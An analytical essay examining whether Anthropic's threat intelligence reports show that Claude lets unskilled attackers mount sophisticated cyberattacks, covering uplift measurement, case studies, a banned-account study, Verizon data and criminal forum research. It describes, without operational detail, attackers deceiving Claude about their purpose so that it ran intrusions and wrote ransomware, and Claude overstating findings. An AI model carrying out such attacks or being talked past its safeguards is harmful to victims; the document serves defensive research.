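# Does Claude let unskilled attackers carry out sophisticated cyberattacks? The evidence in Anthropic's threat intelligence reports

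## What the reports claim and what would count as evidence

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of large language models, which write text and computer code on request. Since April 2025, the company has published reports on people it caught using Claude for crime. The reports cover fraud, propaganda and espionage, and in each one Anthropic claims that AI lets people with little technical skill carry out hacking operations that used to need experts. If this is true, the need for years of training no longer limits how many people can mount a serious attack, and victims can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack came from a skilled attacker.

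The reports are the work of Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which belongs to Safeguards, the part of the company that works to prevent misuse of its models. The first, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), has "March 2025" in its full title but came out on 23 April. The second, *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), signed by Alex Moix, Ken Lebedev and Jacob Klein, came out on 27 August. Reuters covered it the same day in *Anthropic thwarts hacker attempts to misuse Claude AI for cybercrime* (2025). The third, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), came out on 13 November.

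Anthropic's threat intelligence team works to stop abuse, and its published cases are a by-product of that work. Automated classifiers screen users' requests and Claude's answers, and other software summarises large numbers of conversations. Investigators use both to find suspicious accounts. They work out what the account holder was doing, ban the account and pass technical traces to partners. For a published case, the team has a detailed record of what someone asked Claude to do but knows much less about what that person did elsewhere.

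### Three wordings of the claim

| Report | Wording | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI speeds up less sophisticated actors, "potentially allowing them to operate at a level" once open only to more proficient people | A possibility |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | "Actors with few technical skills have used AI to conduct complex operations" that once took years of training | Something that has happened |
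| Anthropic, November 2025 | "Less experienced and less resourced groups can now potentially perform large-scale attacks" like the one in the report | A forecast |

The March report's wording fits its evidence. The report describes one case of a novice building malware (software written to damage or spy on a computer), and Anthropic said it had not confirmed that the malware had been used in the real world.

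The August report dropped the word "potentially" and claimed that AI had already replaced skill that takes years of training to acquire. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2025) was firmer still, writing that AI "has lowered" the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime and that criminals with few technical skills "are using AI" to commit it. Of the three wordings, only August's could be tested against a set of cases, because it is the only one that says this has happened.

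Anthropic restored the qualifier in its November report, with good reason. It judged the group behind the campaign to be Chinese, state-sponsored and well resourced, so its claim about less experienced groups is an extrapolation. Anthropic reasoned that the attackers wrote little malware and relied on freely available security-testing tools, which Claude operated through custom software. Since anyone can download the tools, the method could spread quickly as AI improves. This argument doesn't establish how much skill went into the custom software, and Anthropic attached the condition "with the right set up" to its own statement about AI doing the work of whole teams. Yet in the same paragraph as the qualified claim, Anthropic stated without qualification that the barriers to sophisticated attacks "have dropped substantially".

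Anthropic later reported that the forecast had come true. In a fourth report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Reuters covered on 10 September 2026, it wrote that the November method had since spread to every class of actor it investigated. One heading reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

### Uplift and baseline

Uplift is the usual word for how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would have achieved without it. The baseline is what the attacker could have done without AI, including by using search engines, ready-made tools and hired help. A claim about uplift depends on getting that baseline right.

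In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift in much the same way, as the extra ability to cause harm that a model gives its user beyond what conventional tools already allow. They write it as a ratio, U = HAI/H, where HAI is how well people perform a task with AI and H is how well they perform it without AI. A value of 1 means that AI added nothing. If people cannot do the task at all without AI, H is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a separate warning flag, a sign that the model has made a harmless person capable of harm. They also insist that people working without AI should have web search and the other resources they would normally use. Without these, H falls and the model looks more dangerous than it is.

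The baseline is a little different for a whole population of attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses past incidents and expert review to estimate the damage done by attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimates how much AI would increase that damage.

Both baselines compare AI with no AI. To measure what *Claude* adds, we would need to compare an attacker using Claude with the same attacker using another company's model. Anthropic wrote in August and again in November that its cases probably reflect how people misuse all the leading models. If that is right, many of these attackers could have switched to another model, and Claude adds less over its rivals than AI adds over no AI.

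Anthropic did not define uplift in any of the three 2025 reports. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for experiments on people using AI, the leading organisations' definitions of the term contradict one another. Anthropic's use of it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks "lacks a methodological definition", while OpenAI rarely uses the word and, when it does, means the change from one model version to the next.

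Since its September 2026 report, Anthropic has defined uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, assessed in terms of speed, scale and depth. This is the right comparison, but the definition gives no way to estimate the harm the actor would have caused without AI. The results Anthropic cites, such as breaches completed in two to three hours and single operators handling dozens of victims at once, are for attackers who had AI. The definition also counts harm caused, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues count the ability to cause it. Someone who builds working malware with Claude but never uses it has gained a good deal by Vaccaro and colleagues' standard and nothing by Anthropic's.

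### Skill and labour

"AI helps attackers" can mean two things, and the reports often run them together.

Lowering the skill barrier means that AI lets a person carry out a kind of attack they couldn't before. For example, someone who has never learned to program describes a piece of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), and Claude writes it. Saving labour means that a capable attacker does more, works faster, or needs fewer people. For example, an experienced intruder who used to search one company's network by hand now has Claude search ten overnight.

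Other researchers distinguish a lower skill barrier from saved labour. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the first "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, and the second "throughput uplift", which raises the speed and scale of attacks. Murray and colleagues divide risk further into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. A lower skill barrier would first increase the number of attackers, while saved labour would increase the attempts per attacker. A rise in the total number of attacks could come from either, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

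Anthropic's August account of an extortion campaign mixes claims about labour and skill. The attacker used Claude Code, an agentic coding tool, which means the model runs commands and acts on the results instead of only answering questions. Anthropic concluded that a single operator could now have the impact of an entire criminal team, which is a claim about labour. It then predicted more such operations because AI "lowers the barrier to entry", which is a claim about skill. Yet in the announcement Anthropic called this same person "a sophisticated cybercriminal". The November report also shifts from labour to skill in consecutive sentences, from AI doing the work of teams of experienced hackers to less experienced groups mounting large attacks. In September 2026, the paragraph under the heading about unsophisticated attackers begins with AI closing the gap in "labor and tooling".

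Anthropic's position has some merit, because the members of a hacking team may have different skills. One may know databases and another may know how to hide from antivirus software. A lone operator who replaces the team with Claude may therefore be gaining skills they never had as well as saving time. But the size of an attack isn't enough to show this, so the claim needs evidence about the particular operator.

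### Why cases cannot measure uplift

Suppose that 100 novices try to break into a company's network, and that 5 would succeed with ready-made tools and 12 with AI. The uplift from AI is then 7 percentage points. Expressed as a ratio, as Vaccaro and colleagues do, it is 12/5, or 2.4.

Now suppose that all 100 use AI. Investigators at the company behind the model might catch 4 of the 12 who get in, and could write 4 accurate accounts of a novice who used AI and broke into a network. They would not see the baseline of 5, because break-ins with ready-made tools leave nothing on an AI company's servers. The 4 accounts would read the same if the baseline were 0, meaning AI made every break-in possible, or 12, meaning AI made no difference to the total. Such accounts can show that attackers used AI, but they can't be used to measure uplift, however many there are.

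Even someone who knew the baseline could not tell which of the break-ins AI had caused. If anyone who could break in with ready-made tools could also do so with AI, then 5 of the 12 would have got in without AI, and an account picked at random has a 7 in 12 chance, about 58 per cent, of describing a person who needed it.

The real accounts in the reports are not a random sample. Anthropic chose the March cases because they "clearly illustrate emerging trends", though it also called them representative of broader patterns. It describes the September 2026 cases as the most notable and novel ones and says they "aren't typical misuse". A larger sample does not remove this bias by itself. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 banned accounts, but only ones with enough detail to classify. People who tried with Claude and failed, 88 out of 100 in the example,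 hardly appear. Counting them would at least give the success rate with AI, which is one of the two rates the comparison needs.

The other half of the evidence has to come from people without AI. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave AI to half of their participants and withheld it from the rest. They recorded task completion and speed separately to distinguish gains in skill from savings in labour. But volunteers in a trial lack the motive of criminals and the months they can put into an attack. Case reports describe actual attackers, and a single well-documented case can establish that a novice used AI to do something they could not have done otherwise. How close a given case comes to establishing this depends on the answers to three questions.

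1. *How does anyone know the attacker's skill?* Investigators mostly infer it from the conversations with Claude. Someone who asks what a basic command does is probably a beginner. Someone who asks for finished code may be a beginner too, or may be an expert who would rather not type it, and the August report has a malware developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well and still leaned heavily on Claude to write the program. Work that the person did before using AI is better evidence.

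2. *What would the attacker have managed without AI?* It is not enough that they could not have written the tool, if they could have bought one. The ransomware in the August report was on sale to other criminals for $400 to $1,200, and a buyer at that price needs neither Claude nor any knowledge of encryption.

3. *Did anyone confirm harm?* Confirmed harm means evidence that an attack or tool reached real victims, beyond evidence that someone built it or offered it for sale. In three of the four March cases Anthropic had no such confirmation. It also matters who did the confirming, since Anthropic sees what happens on Claude, while the victim, or an investigator working for the victim, sees what happened on the network.

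## The cases, the attackers' skill and the harm confirmed

In its three 2025 reports, Anthropic describes seven cases in which someone used Claude to break into computers or build tools for doing so. The table adds an eighth case, the North Korean IT workers who committed employment fraud, because Anthropic bases much of its claim about skill on them. The GTG numbers are Anthropic's labels for the people and groups it tracks.

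| Actor and report | Skill, as Anthropic describes it | What Claude did | Harm confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice malware builder, March | "Limited formal coding skills" | Helped write a malware builder and tools for exposing people's identities | None |
| Security camera actor, March | "Sophisticated development skills" | Rewrote and extended tools for collecting leaked passwords | None |
| GTG-5004, ransomware seller, August | "Only basic coding skills"; appears unable to build the core parts without AI | Wrote the ransomware | Offered for sale; no victims reported |
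| North Korean IT workers, August | Appear unable to write or debug code without AI | Helped with applications, interviews and daily work | Real jobs held, according to public reporting |
| GTG-2002, extortionist, August | "A sophisticated cybercriminal" | Ran intrusions, sorted stolen data, wrote ransom notes | Data stolen; at least 17 organisations "potentially" affected |
| Russian-speaking malware developer, August | Strong knowledge of the inner workings of Windows | Wrote much of the code | Malware in circulation; no victims confirmed |
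| Chinese actor in Vietnam, August | Expertise in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases | Wrote tools, gave advice, analysed results | "Appears" to have breached telecoms companies and government databases |
| GTG-1002, November | State-sponsored, well resourced, professionally coordinated | 80 to 90% of the tactical work | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets |

### The low-skill cases

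Anthropic could follow the March novice's progress from simple tools to complex ones. The malware builder began as a generator of short scripts and became a program with a graphical interface for producing malware meant to get past security software. Anthropic calls this malware "undetectable" but gives no test results. A second toolkit grew to include facial recognition and dark web searches. But Anthropic thinks the person probably got the basic version of that toolkit ready-made, and nobody knows how much they could have done with better ready-made tools.

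GTG-5004, who is based in the UK, had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January 2025. Anthropic analysed the ransomware and judged it capable, so the case is good evidence that a person with little skill can produce working malware. The evidence that the seller lacked skill is weaker. Anthropic inferred this from the seller's dependence on Claude, and said only that the seller "does not appear capable" of writing the encryption unaided. Two pages later, it drops that qualification and describes people who "cannot" do so.

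The baseline is also hard to establish here, because GTG-5004 was a seller who, without Claude, might have hired a programmer or resold somebody else's kit. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic wrote that other criminals had bought the packages, but it identified no buyer, victim or ransom payment in either document.

Anthropic has better evidence that the North Korean workers had little skill, because they asked questions that a competent engineer would rarely need to ask. The report's examples, which Anthropic's team simulated, include how to check whether a programming language is installed and what an emoticon means. About 80% of the workers' use of Claude was consistent with already having a job, and 61% of it was for building the parts of websites that users see.

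The harm in this case is real. According to public reporting, such workers hold jobs at Fortune 500 companies, and the FBI estimates that the scheme earns North Korea hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The scheme is older than language models, so workers whom the regime had trained for years also earned some of that money. Anthropic argues that AI has removed the need for that training, but it doesn't say how many workers there were before and after. Its evidence is about ordinary programming and office English, and holding a job under a false name doesn't require breaking into a computer system.

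In several other fraud cases, the attackers similarly gained fluency in a foreign language. In March, scammers posing as recruiters had Claude rewrite their clumsy English as a native speaker would. In August, Anthropic described a chat bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that used Claude and other models to write romance scam messages. Anthropic described the August operators who processed stolen card numbers and browsing data as already technically advanced.

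### The skilled cases

GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal records from a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution, among others. It demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 from each victim, occasionally more. Anthropic does not report that anyone paid. It describes the 17 organisations as "potentially" affected in the report and as "targeted" in the announcement, so fewer than 17 may have lost data.

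This attacker gave Claude a standing file of instructions with preferred methods for each stage of an intrusion. Unless they copied those instructions, they knew how intrusions work. Claude still made many of the decisions, including which data to take, and it wrote new code when security software detected the first version. So Claude may have given the attacker some abilities they lacked, as well as saving them time.

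Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described the case to The Verge as a saving in labour. He said "a sophisticated actor" can now do alone what would otherwise have taken perhaps a team of sophisticated actors. OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat* also includes the remark.

Anthropic describes the Russian-speaking developer as someone who understands Windows internals, low-level programming and modern ways of evading detection, even though it filed this person under "no-code malware", a label that suggests someone who can't program. Within two hours of Claude writing the code, samples appeared on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file for checking. The uploads came from Russia, the UK and Ukraine, and Anthropic took them as a sign of possible deployment. They could also have come from the developer or associates testing whether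 antivirus programs would catch the malware.

The Chinese attacker in the Vietnam case used Claude over a nine-month campaign, in 12 of the 14 categories of attacker behaviour in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking methods. The attacker already had broad expertise and used Claude for advice, programming and analysis.

In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude did far more of the work. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. People made perhaps four to six critical decisions across a whole campaign against one target, according to Anthropic's announcement.

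These figures leave out the work of building the system that directed Claude. Klein said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that "the hardest part of this entire system was building this framework," which people had to do. He estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without the system. That saved a lot of labour for a group that could afford skilled developers, but a novice would first have to build the framework or get it from someone else.

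### Why the confirmed break-ins belong to skilled attackers

Skilled attackers were behind every break-in that Anthropic confirmed or thought likely in 2025. Neither of the low-skill malware makers has a known victim. The security camera actor was skilled but has no confirmed victims either.

Part of the pattern arises because Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude, a limit it acknowledged in November. GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 had Claude carry out the intrusions, so Anthropic could watch the thefts as they happened. The March novice and GTG-5004 had Claude write malware to run on other people's computers, which Anthropic can't see. Its logs would look the same whether that malware hurt nobody or hundreds of people.

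But this can't explain the whole pattern. None of the 2025 reports describes a novice directing Claude Code through a series of break-ins the way GTG-2002 did. Anthropic would have been well placed to notice such a case. It would also have had good reason to publish it, because it picks cases to illustrate emerging trends and this one would have strongly supported its claim.

One reason may be that Claude's output needed checking. Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings" during the GTG-1002 campaign and occasionally made up data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

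Claude's errors are a bigger obstacle for a novice than for an expert. Anyone can discover that a password is useless by trying it, but a person has to know what a real result looks like to recognise that a "secret" document is already public or that a scan has missed half the network. GTG-1002 had people with that knowledge. CyberScoop counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a human checked Claude's output or sent it back to work. A novice would waste time on imaginary findings and abandon targets that were open.

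Attackers have since automated some of the checking. In September 2026, Anthropic described one group whose system retested each finding to see whether the access worked, and another that instructed its AI agents to require evidence. The people who set up these systems already knew what needed checking. But Anthropic also found several groups using attack frameworks that anyone can download. If a framework has good checks built in, a novice who uses it doesn't need to design them.

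### Criticism of the November report

Critics first complained that the November report lacked detail. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that defenders use to recognise an attack. He added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Klein replied, also to CyberScoop, that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

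Indicators would help outsiders confirm that the attack took place, but they would reveal little about the attackers' skill or what AI contributed. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up, which "could have been done with standard tooling", or how often people had to step in. Anthropic has partly answered the question about how often people stepped in, but not the others.

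Beaumont and Anthropic agree that the tools were ordinary. Beaumont therefore saw little that was new for defenders, but Anthropic expected the method to spread because it needed only ordinary tools. The results were modest. Anthropic reported only "a handful" of successful intrusions from about 30 targets and did not give the exact number. Nobody outside the group knows how many intrusions a human team with the same tools would have achieved.

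Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that Claude had been so cooperative. He told Ars Technica, in remarks that also appear in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, that he refused to believe attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". He also asked why models would give these attackers what they want 90% of the time. Anthropic says the operators deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. If Tentler took his 90% from Anthropic's report, he misread it. The report's figure is the share of the work that AI did, which could be 90% even if Claude did much of it badly.

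Others suspected a commercial motive. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the report "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want to shape regulation to their advantage. His reply appears in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. LeCun also had a commercial interest, because Meta competed with Anthropic.

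Anthropic benefits from the story, and in the same report it recommended that security teams use AI for defence, arguing that they need the same abilities that attackers misuse. This commercial interest is a reason to want outside confirmation, though it doesn't make the account false. Another reason is that Anthropic wrote in its original announcement that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in all, "often multiple per second".

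Many outsiders accepted the account. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* presented the campaign as the start of a new era in cyber warfare. Toby Murray's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) noted that respected experts were urging defenders to invest before more such attacks arrived. Uren's *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* (2025) described "a real speed and scale benefit" for attackers who don't mind being noticed. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that tools like Claude offer speed and scale, though she wondered why a state group would choose a closely watched American model over one of its own. Uren and Saade describe savings in labour, so one can accept the November report's full account of the campaign without accepting its prediction about less experienced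 groups.

Anthropic has been more open since then. In September 2026 it published indicators for several new cases. For part of one case, in which suspected Russian spies used hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach guests, it could also point to Microsoft's July account of the same method. Neither step lets outsiders check the GTG-1002 case.

### The September 2026 cases

Anthropic claimed in a heading that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and gave three kinds of example: a hacktivist, some financially motivated individuals and a state espionage operator. The espionage operator can't support that claim, since Anthropic links the operator to a known Russian espionage group. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, summarised the findings as AI taking over the work that used to set state-backed teams apart.

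The criminals were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. Anthropic observed that they often did not understand the systems they had entered. They gave the AI a goal and let it work out the details, and in that respect it replaced knowledge that an intruder would once have needed. But Anthropic also includes them among "several advanced threat actors", so they weren't beginners.

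The case of the hacktivist, GTG-50029, comes closest to fitting the claim. In spring 2026 this French-speaking attacker, working alone, targeted European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers. The attacker broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. They took about 140,000 records from a campaign management platform, including people's political opinions. They also built a search engine with tens of millions of entries that let anyone look up people connected with the targeted political movement by name. The confirmed harm is far greater than in any low-skill case from 2025.

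But Anthropic says little about how skilled this person was. It presents the case as AI turning "low-level 'hacktivists'" into serious threats, though "lone" and "hacktivist" mean only that the person acted alone and for a cause. The attacker got into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and used Claude to develop and debug the attack in a single session. Anthropic doesn't say whether the person or Claude found the flaw. The attacker also built a tool for finding and using other people's stolen access to AI models, and a framework that managed several AI agents and compared findings from different models.

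GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, who targeted about 50 organisations. They broke into an education technology company and a retailer, and took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. One of their automated workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a month. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* credits the flaw-finding to the two students alone, a claim Anthropic does not make.

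The students were studying computer and communication engineering, so they were not typical novices. One had already interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. Claude may still have let a student contribute to this kind of work several years sooner, which would be a real gain in skill even for someone who already had relevant training.

A low-skill attacker is someone who could not write or adapt the tools for an attack without help. Claude helped with the custom scanners and frameworks in these cases, so the finished tools don't settle whether their builders were low-skill. They do show that the builders knew what to ask for and how the parts of an operation fit together, which takes skill, though less than writing all the code. The students' studies and internship are evidence of their skill from outside their conversations with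 Claude. Anthropic has published nothing comparable for GTG-50029 and doesn't say what the person could do before they started using AI.

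## Banned accounts, criminal forums and defenders' reports

Anthropic picked its published cases because they were notable, so they show little about what a typical attacker gets from AI. In June 2026 the company published a study of a larger sample, which is more useful for that.

### How Anthropic scored 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account holder did with Claude and matched it to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, which gave them 13,873 observations. Two-thirds of the account holders (560) used Claude to write malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, spreading from the first computer an intruder controls to others on the same network.

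The team then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up three numbers:

- Threat (0 to 35 points) covers the person's intent, their apparent technical skill, any other intelligence about them and their efforts to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability (0 to 35) covers how much Claude could help with the harm they wanted to do, and how they reached Claude. Claude Code and the programming interface score highest because they let people automate an attack.
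- Impact (0 to 30) covers the actual or potential consequences, as investigators and automated classifiers judge them.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add the scores instead, so that cases with a zero still get attention. Suppose someone builds working malware and gets 25 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, because nobody has found a victim. The total is then 55. The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

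The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily. Most of the movement was from low risk to medium. Anthropic also gave the American telecoms company Verizon data on 793 banned actors for its annual study, the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Fewer than 1% of those actors had a high or critical rating.

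Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Scores would go up if Anthropic's investigators got better at noticing what intruders do inside a network, even if the intruders behaved as before. Claude also changed during the year. Because the vulnerability points depend on how much the model can help, a more capable Claude could raise an account's score even if its user stayed the same. That would be a real increase in the help attackers can get from AI, but for experts as well as novices.

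The techniques also changed slightly. Intruders' use of Claude to find accounts inside networks they had already entered rose by 8.9%, while the use of Claude for phishing (tricking people with fake messages) fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues write that more low- and mid-skill people were using Claude in live operations by the second half of the year. This is the finding in the study closest to Anthropic's claim about unskilled attackers, but they don't say how many of these people there were.

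### Why skill and risk were only weakly related

Accounts' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their score (r = 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (r² ≈ 0.08). We would expect a stronger correlation if only experts could run dangerous operations.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concluded that less sophisticated attackers can now have AI do the work inside a breached network that once required technical knowledge.

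We would expect a weak correlation if AI had made skill matter less, but we don't know how strong the correlation is among attackers who don't use AI. Beginners have been downloading hacking tools for decades, so skill may already have been a poor guide to how dangerous someone was.

The way Anthropic selected accounts for the study could also have weakened the correlation. Suppose that 100 novices and 100 experts use Claude, and that 10 of the novices and 60 of the experts ask for help with something dangerous. Anthropic bans those 70 people and studies them. Experts were six times as likely to ask for dangerous help, but everyone in the study asked for it, so skill seems to make no difference. Anthropic's real selection was less strict, but it still included only people who had been banned for their behaviour and had left enough detail to classify.

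Another problem is that the study measured how skilled each person looked while using AI rather than how skilled they were without it. Claude graded people from their prompts and their use of tools, considering how much expertise the work required and whether the tools were custom-made. A beginner who gets Claude to build a custom tool might therefore get credit for Claude's expertise.

The study found that people who seemed to have little skill asked Claude for help with nearly as many techniques as experts did, but it can't show how often the help worked.

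### Common techniques can be new to a novice

Verizon's analysis of the 793 actors used 11 months of data from Anthropic, which then added a twelfth month for its own report, so the analysis does not independently confirm Anthropic's study. But Verizon asked a different question, whether attackers were using AI for techniques that are rare in practice.

The median actor sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Verizon measured how rare each technique was by counting the known malware and hacking tools that use it in MITRE's catalogue. The median count across 9,897 observations was 55. Under 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI mostly helps attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect.

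This is good evidence that few of these people were using Claude to attempt exotic attacks. But it can't show whether any of them tried entirely new methods, because every observation had to fit a technique already in the catalogue.

The fact that a technique is common among attackers also doesn't count against uplift, which depends on what a particular attacker could do before using Claude. Hiding malicious code from antivirus software is routine for a professional, and dozens of known programs do it, but someone who has never written a program and gets Claude to do it has still gained an ability.

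The figure of 55 does matter for the baseline, though, because a novice is more likely to find a tool to download or buy when many tools already use a technique. Not all 55 would be available, since MITRE's list includes malware that spy agencies built for their own use. Verizon nevertheless wrote that AI was bringing such techniques within reach of less sophisticated attackers, which may be right but can't be established by counting existing tools.

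Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, so Verizon could also compare what attackers asked Claude for with what happened to victims. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, but 16% of breaches began with it, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggested that AI may improve less experienced groups' English without helping them fool more employees. Its data don't cover fraud against individuals, where better English might matter more.

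The share of breaches that began with attackers exploiting a software flaw rose from 20% to 31%. Exploiting flaws was also a common use of AI, making up 32% of the techniques for getting in that attackers used AI for. AI may have contributed to the rise, but defenders were also falling behind. The typical organisation had about 50% more critical flaws to fix than a year earlier, and the median time to fully fix one rose from 32 days to 43. The breaches in the report took place between November 2024 and October 2025, so they can't reflect anything attackers gained from later models.

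### What criminals tell each other about AI

Beginners who struggle with AI are hard to find in Anthropic's data, but many of them complain on criminal forums. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre for words related to AI. They found 97,895 relevant threads, dated from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, to 10 December 2025.

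They analysed 3,203 of these threads closely. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics a statistical model had identified. A language model picked out the other 2,603 as being about AI-assisted coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

Hughes and colleagues found that low-skill users got little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts already circulating on the forums. People who could already program saved time, because they knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes. One forum user warned that without some programming knowledge "you won't know what part of the code broke". The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability, and no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with "dark AI", meaning chatbots that sellers advertise as free of safety restrictions.

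AI made more difference to crimes that require little hacking. Forum users used it to generate websites for advertising money, run social media bots and write messages for romance scams. Even these schemes took a lot of human work, and many made little money.

Hughes and colleagues explain this by arguing that most cybercrime already runs on tools somebody else made, so programming skill was never the main obstacle. Criminals also need to manage servers, find customers and get their money out without being caught, and a coding assistant doesn't solve most of those problems. If they are right, Anthropic's comparison with attacks that once took years of training uses the wrong baseline for much ordinary cybercrime, because a novice may get from Claude only what they could already have bought cheaply as a ready-made tool.

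The researchers also found that safeguards on mainstream models hindered misuse. After late 2024, forum users complained that ways around them were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. Some of the beginners who got little from AI might therefore have got more from a model without those safeguards.

#### The forums in 2026

The researchers later extended their search to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read a new sample of 575. From January, forum users began adopting Claude for coding in large numbers, as the legitimate software industry was doing. They mostly used it for the general programming that an illegal business needs. Many beginners complained about their results, which Hughes and colleagues took as further evidence that getting anything useful from AI still takes substantial expertise.

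Other users announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Some of them may have built things they couldn't have built before. But if many people gain the same ability at once, it stops being worth much, and forum users reported falling prices for software work.

The language model selected 548 of the 575 threads in the 2026 sample, and the researchers had warned that relying on such a selection alone gives a misleading picture of the forums. The selection favours long discussions of AI coding, so the sample is a poor guide to how common AI use is. But it should be a good place to look for beginners who succeeded with AI and wrote about it, and Hughes and colleagues report few signs of them.

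#### Can forum talk show what attackers do?

Hughes and colleagues criticise case studies from security companies and the security press, writing that there are "clear incentives to present small-scale experimental adoption as a major phenomenon". They say a striking case may show someone trying out a new tool without causing harm at scale, and that AI companies generally don't release the data behind their reports. The criticism applies more to the ransomware seller Anthropic reported in 2025, who has no known victims, than to the extortionist who stole data from several organisations.

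Forum posts are also limited evidence of how attackers use AI, because people who talk about it may not use it and those who use it well may not say so. The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out private groups, professional gangs and governments.

The researchers reply that if AI were bringing large gains, forum members would be selling tools and sharing guides, as they did with earlier innovations. This test is reasonable for tools that are hard to make, but it works less well for AI, because someone who can get a program from Claude doesn't need to buy one. Hughes and colleagues themselves saw that when forum users asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others usually told them to use the AI companies' own products.

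Their search also depended on people mentioning AI. The ransomware seller in Anthropic's August report advertised on criminal forums, but had little reason to tell customers that Claude had written the product. A search for AI terms could easily miss an advertisement like that.

### Low-skill intrusions that other defenders found

In February 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, reported that a low-skill attacker had broken into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February (*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, 2026). Firewalls control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group who used at least two commercial AI services. AWS didn't name the services, so this is evidence about AI in general and not about Claude.

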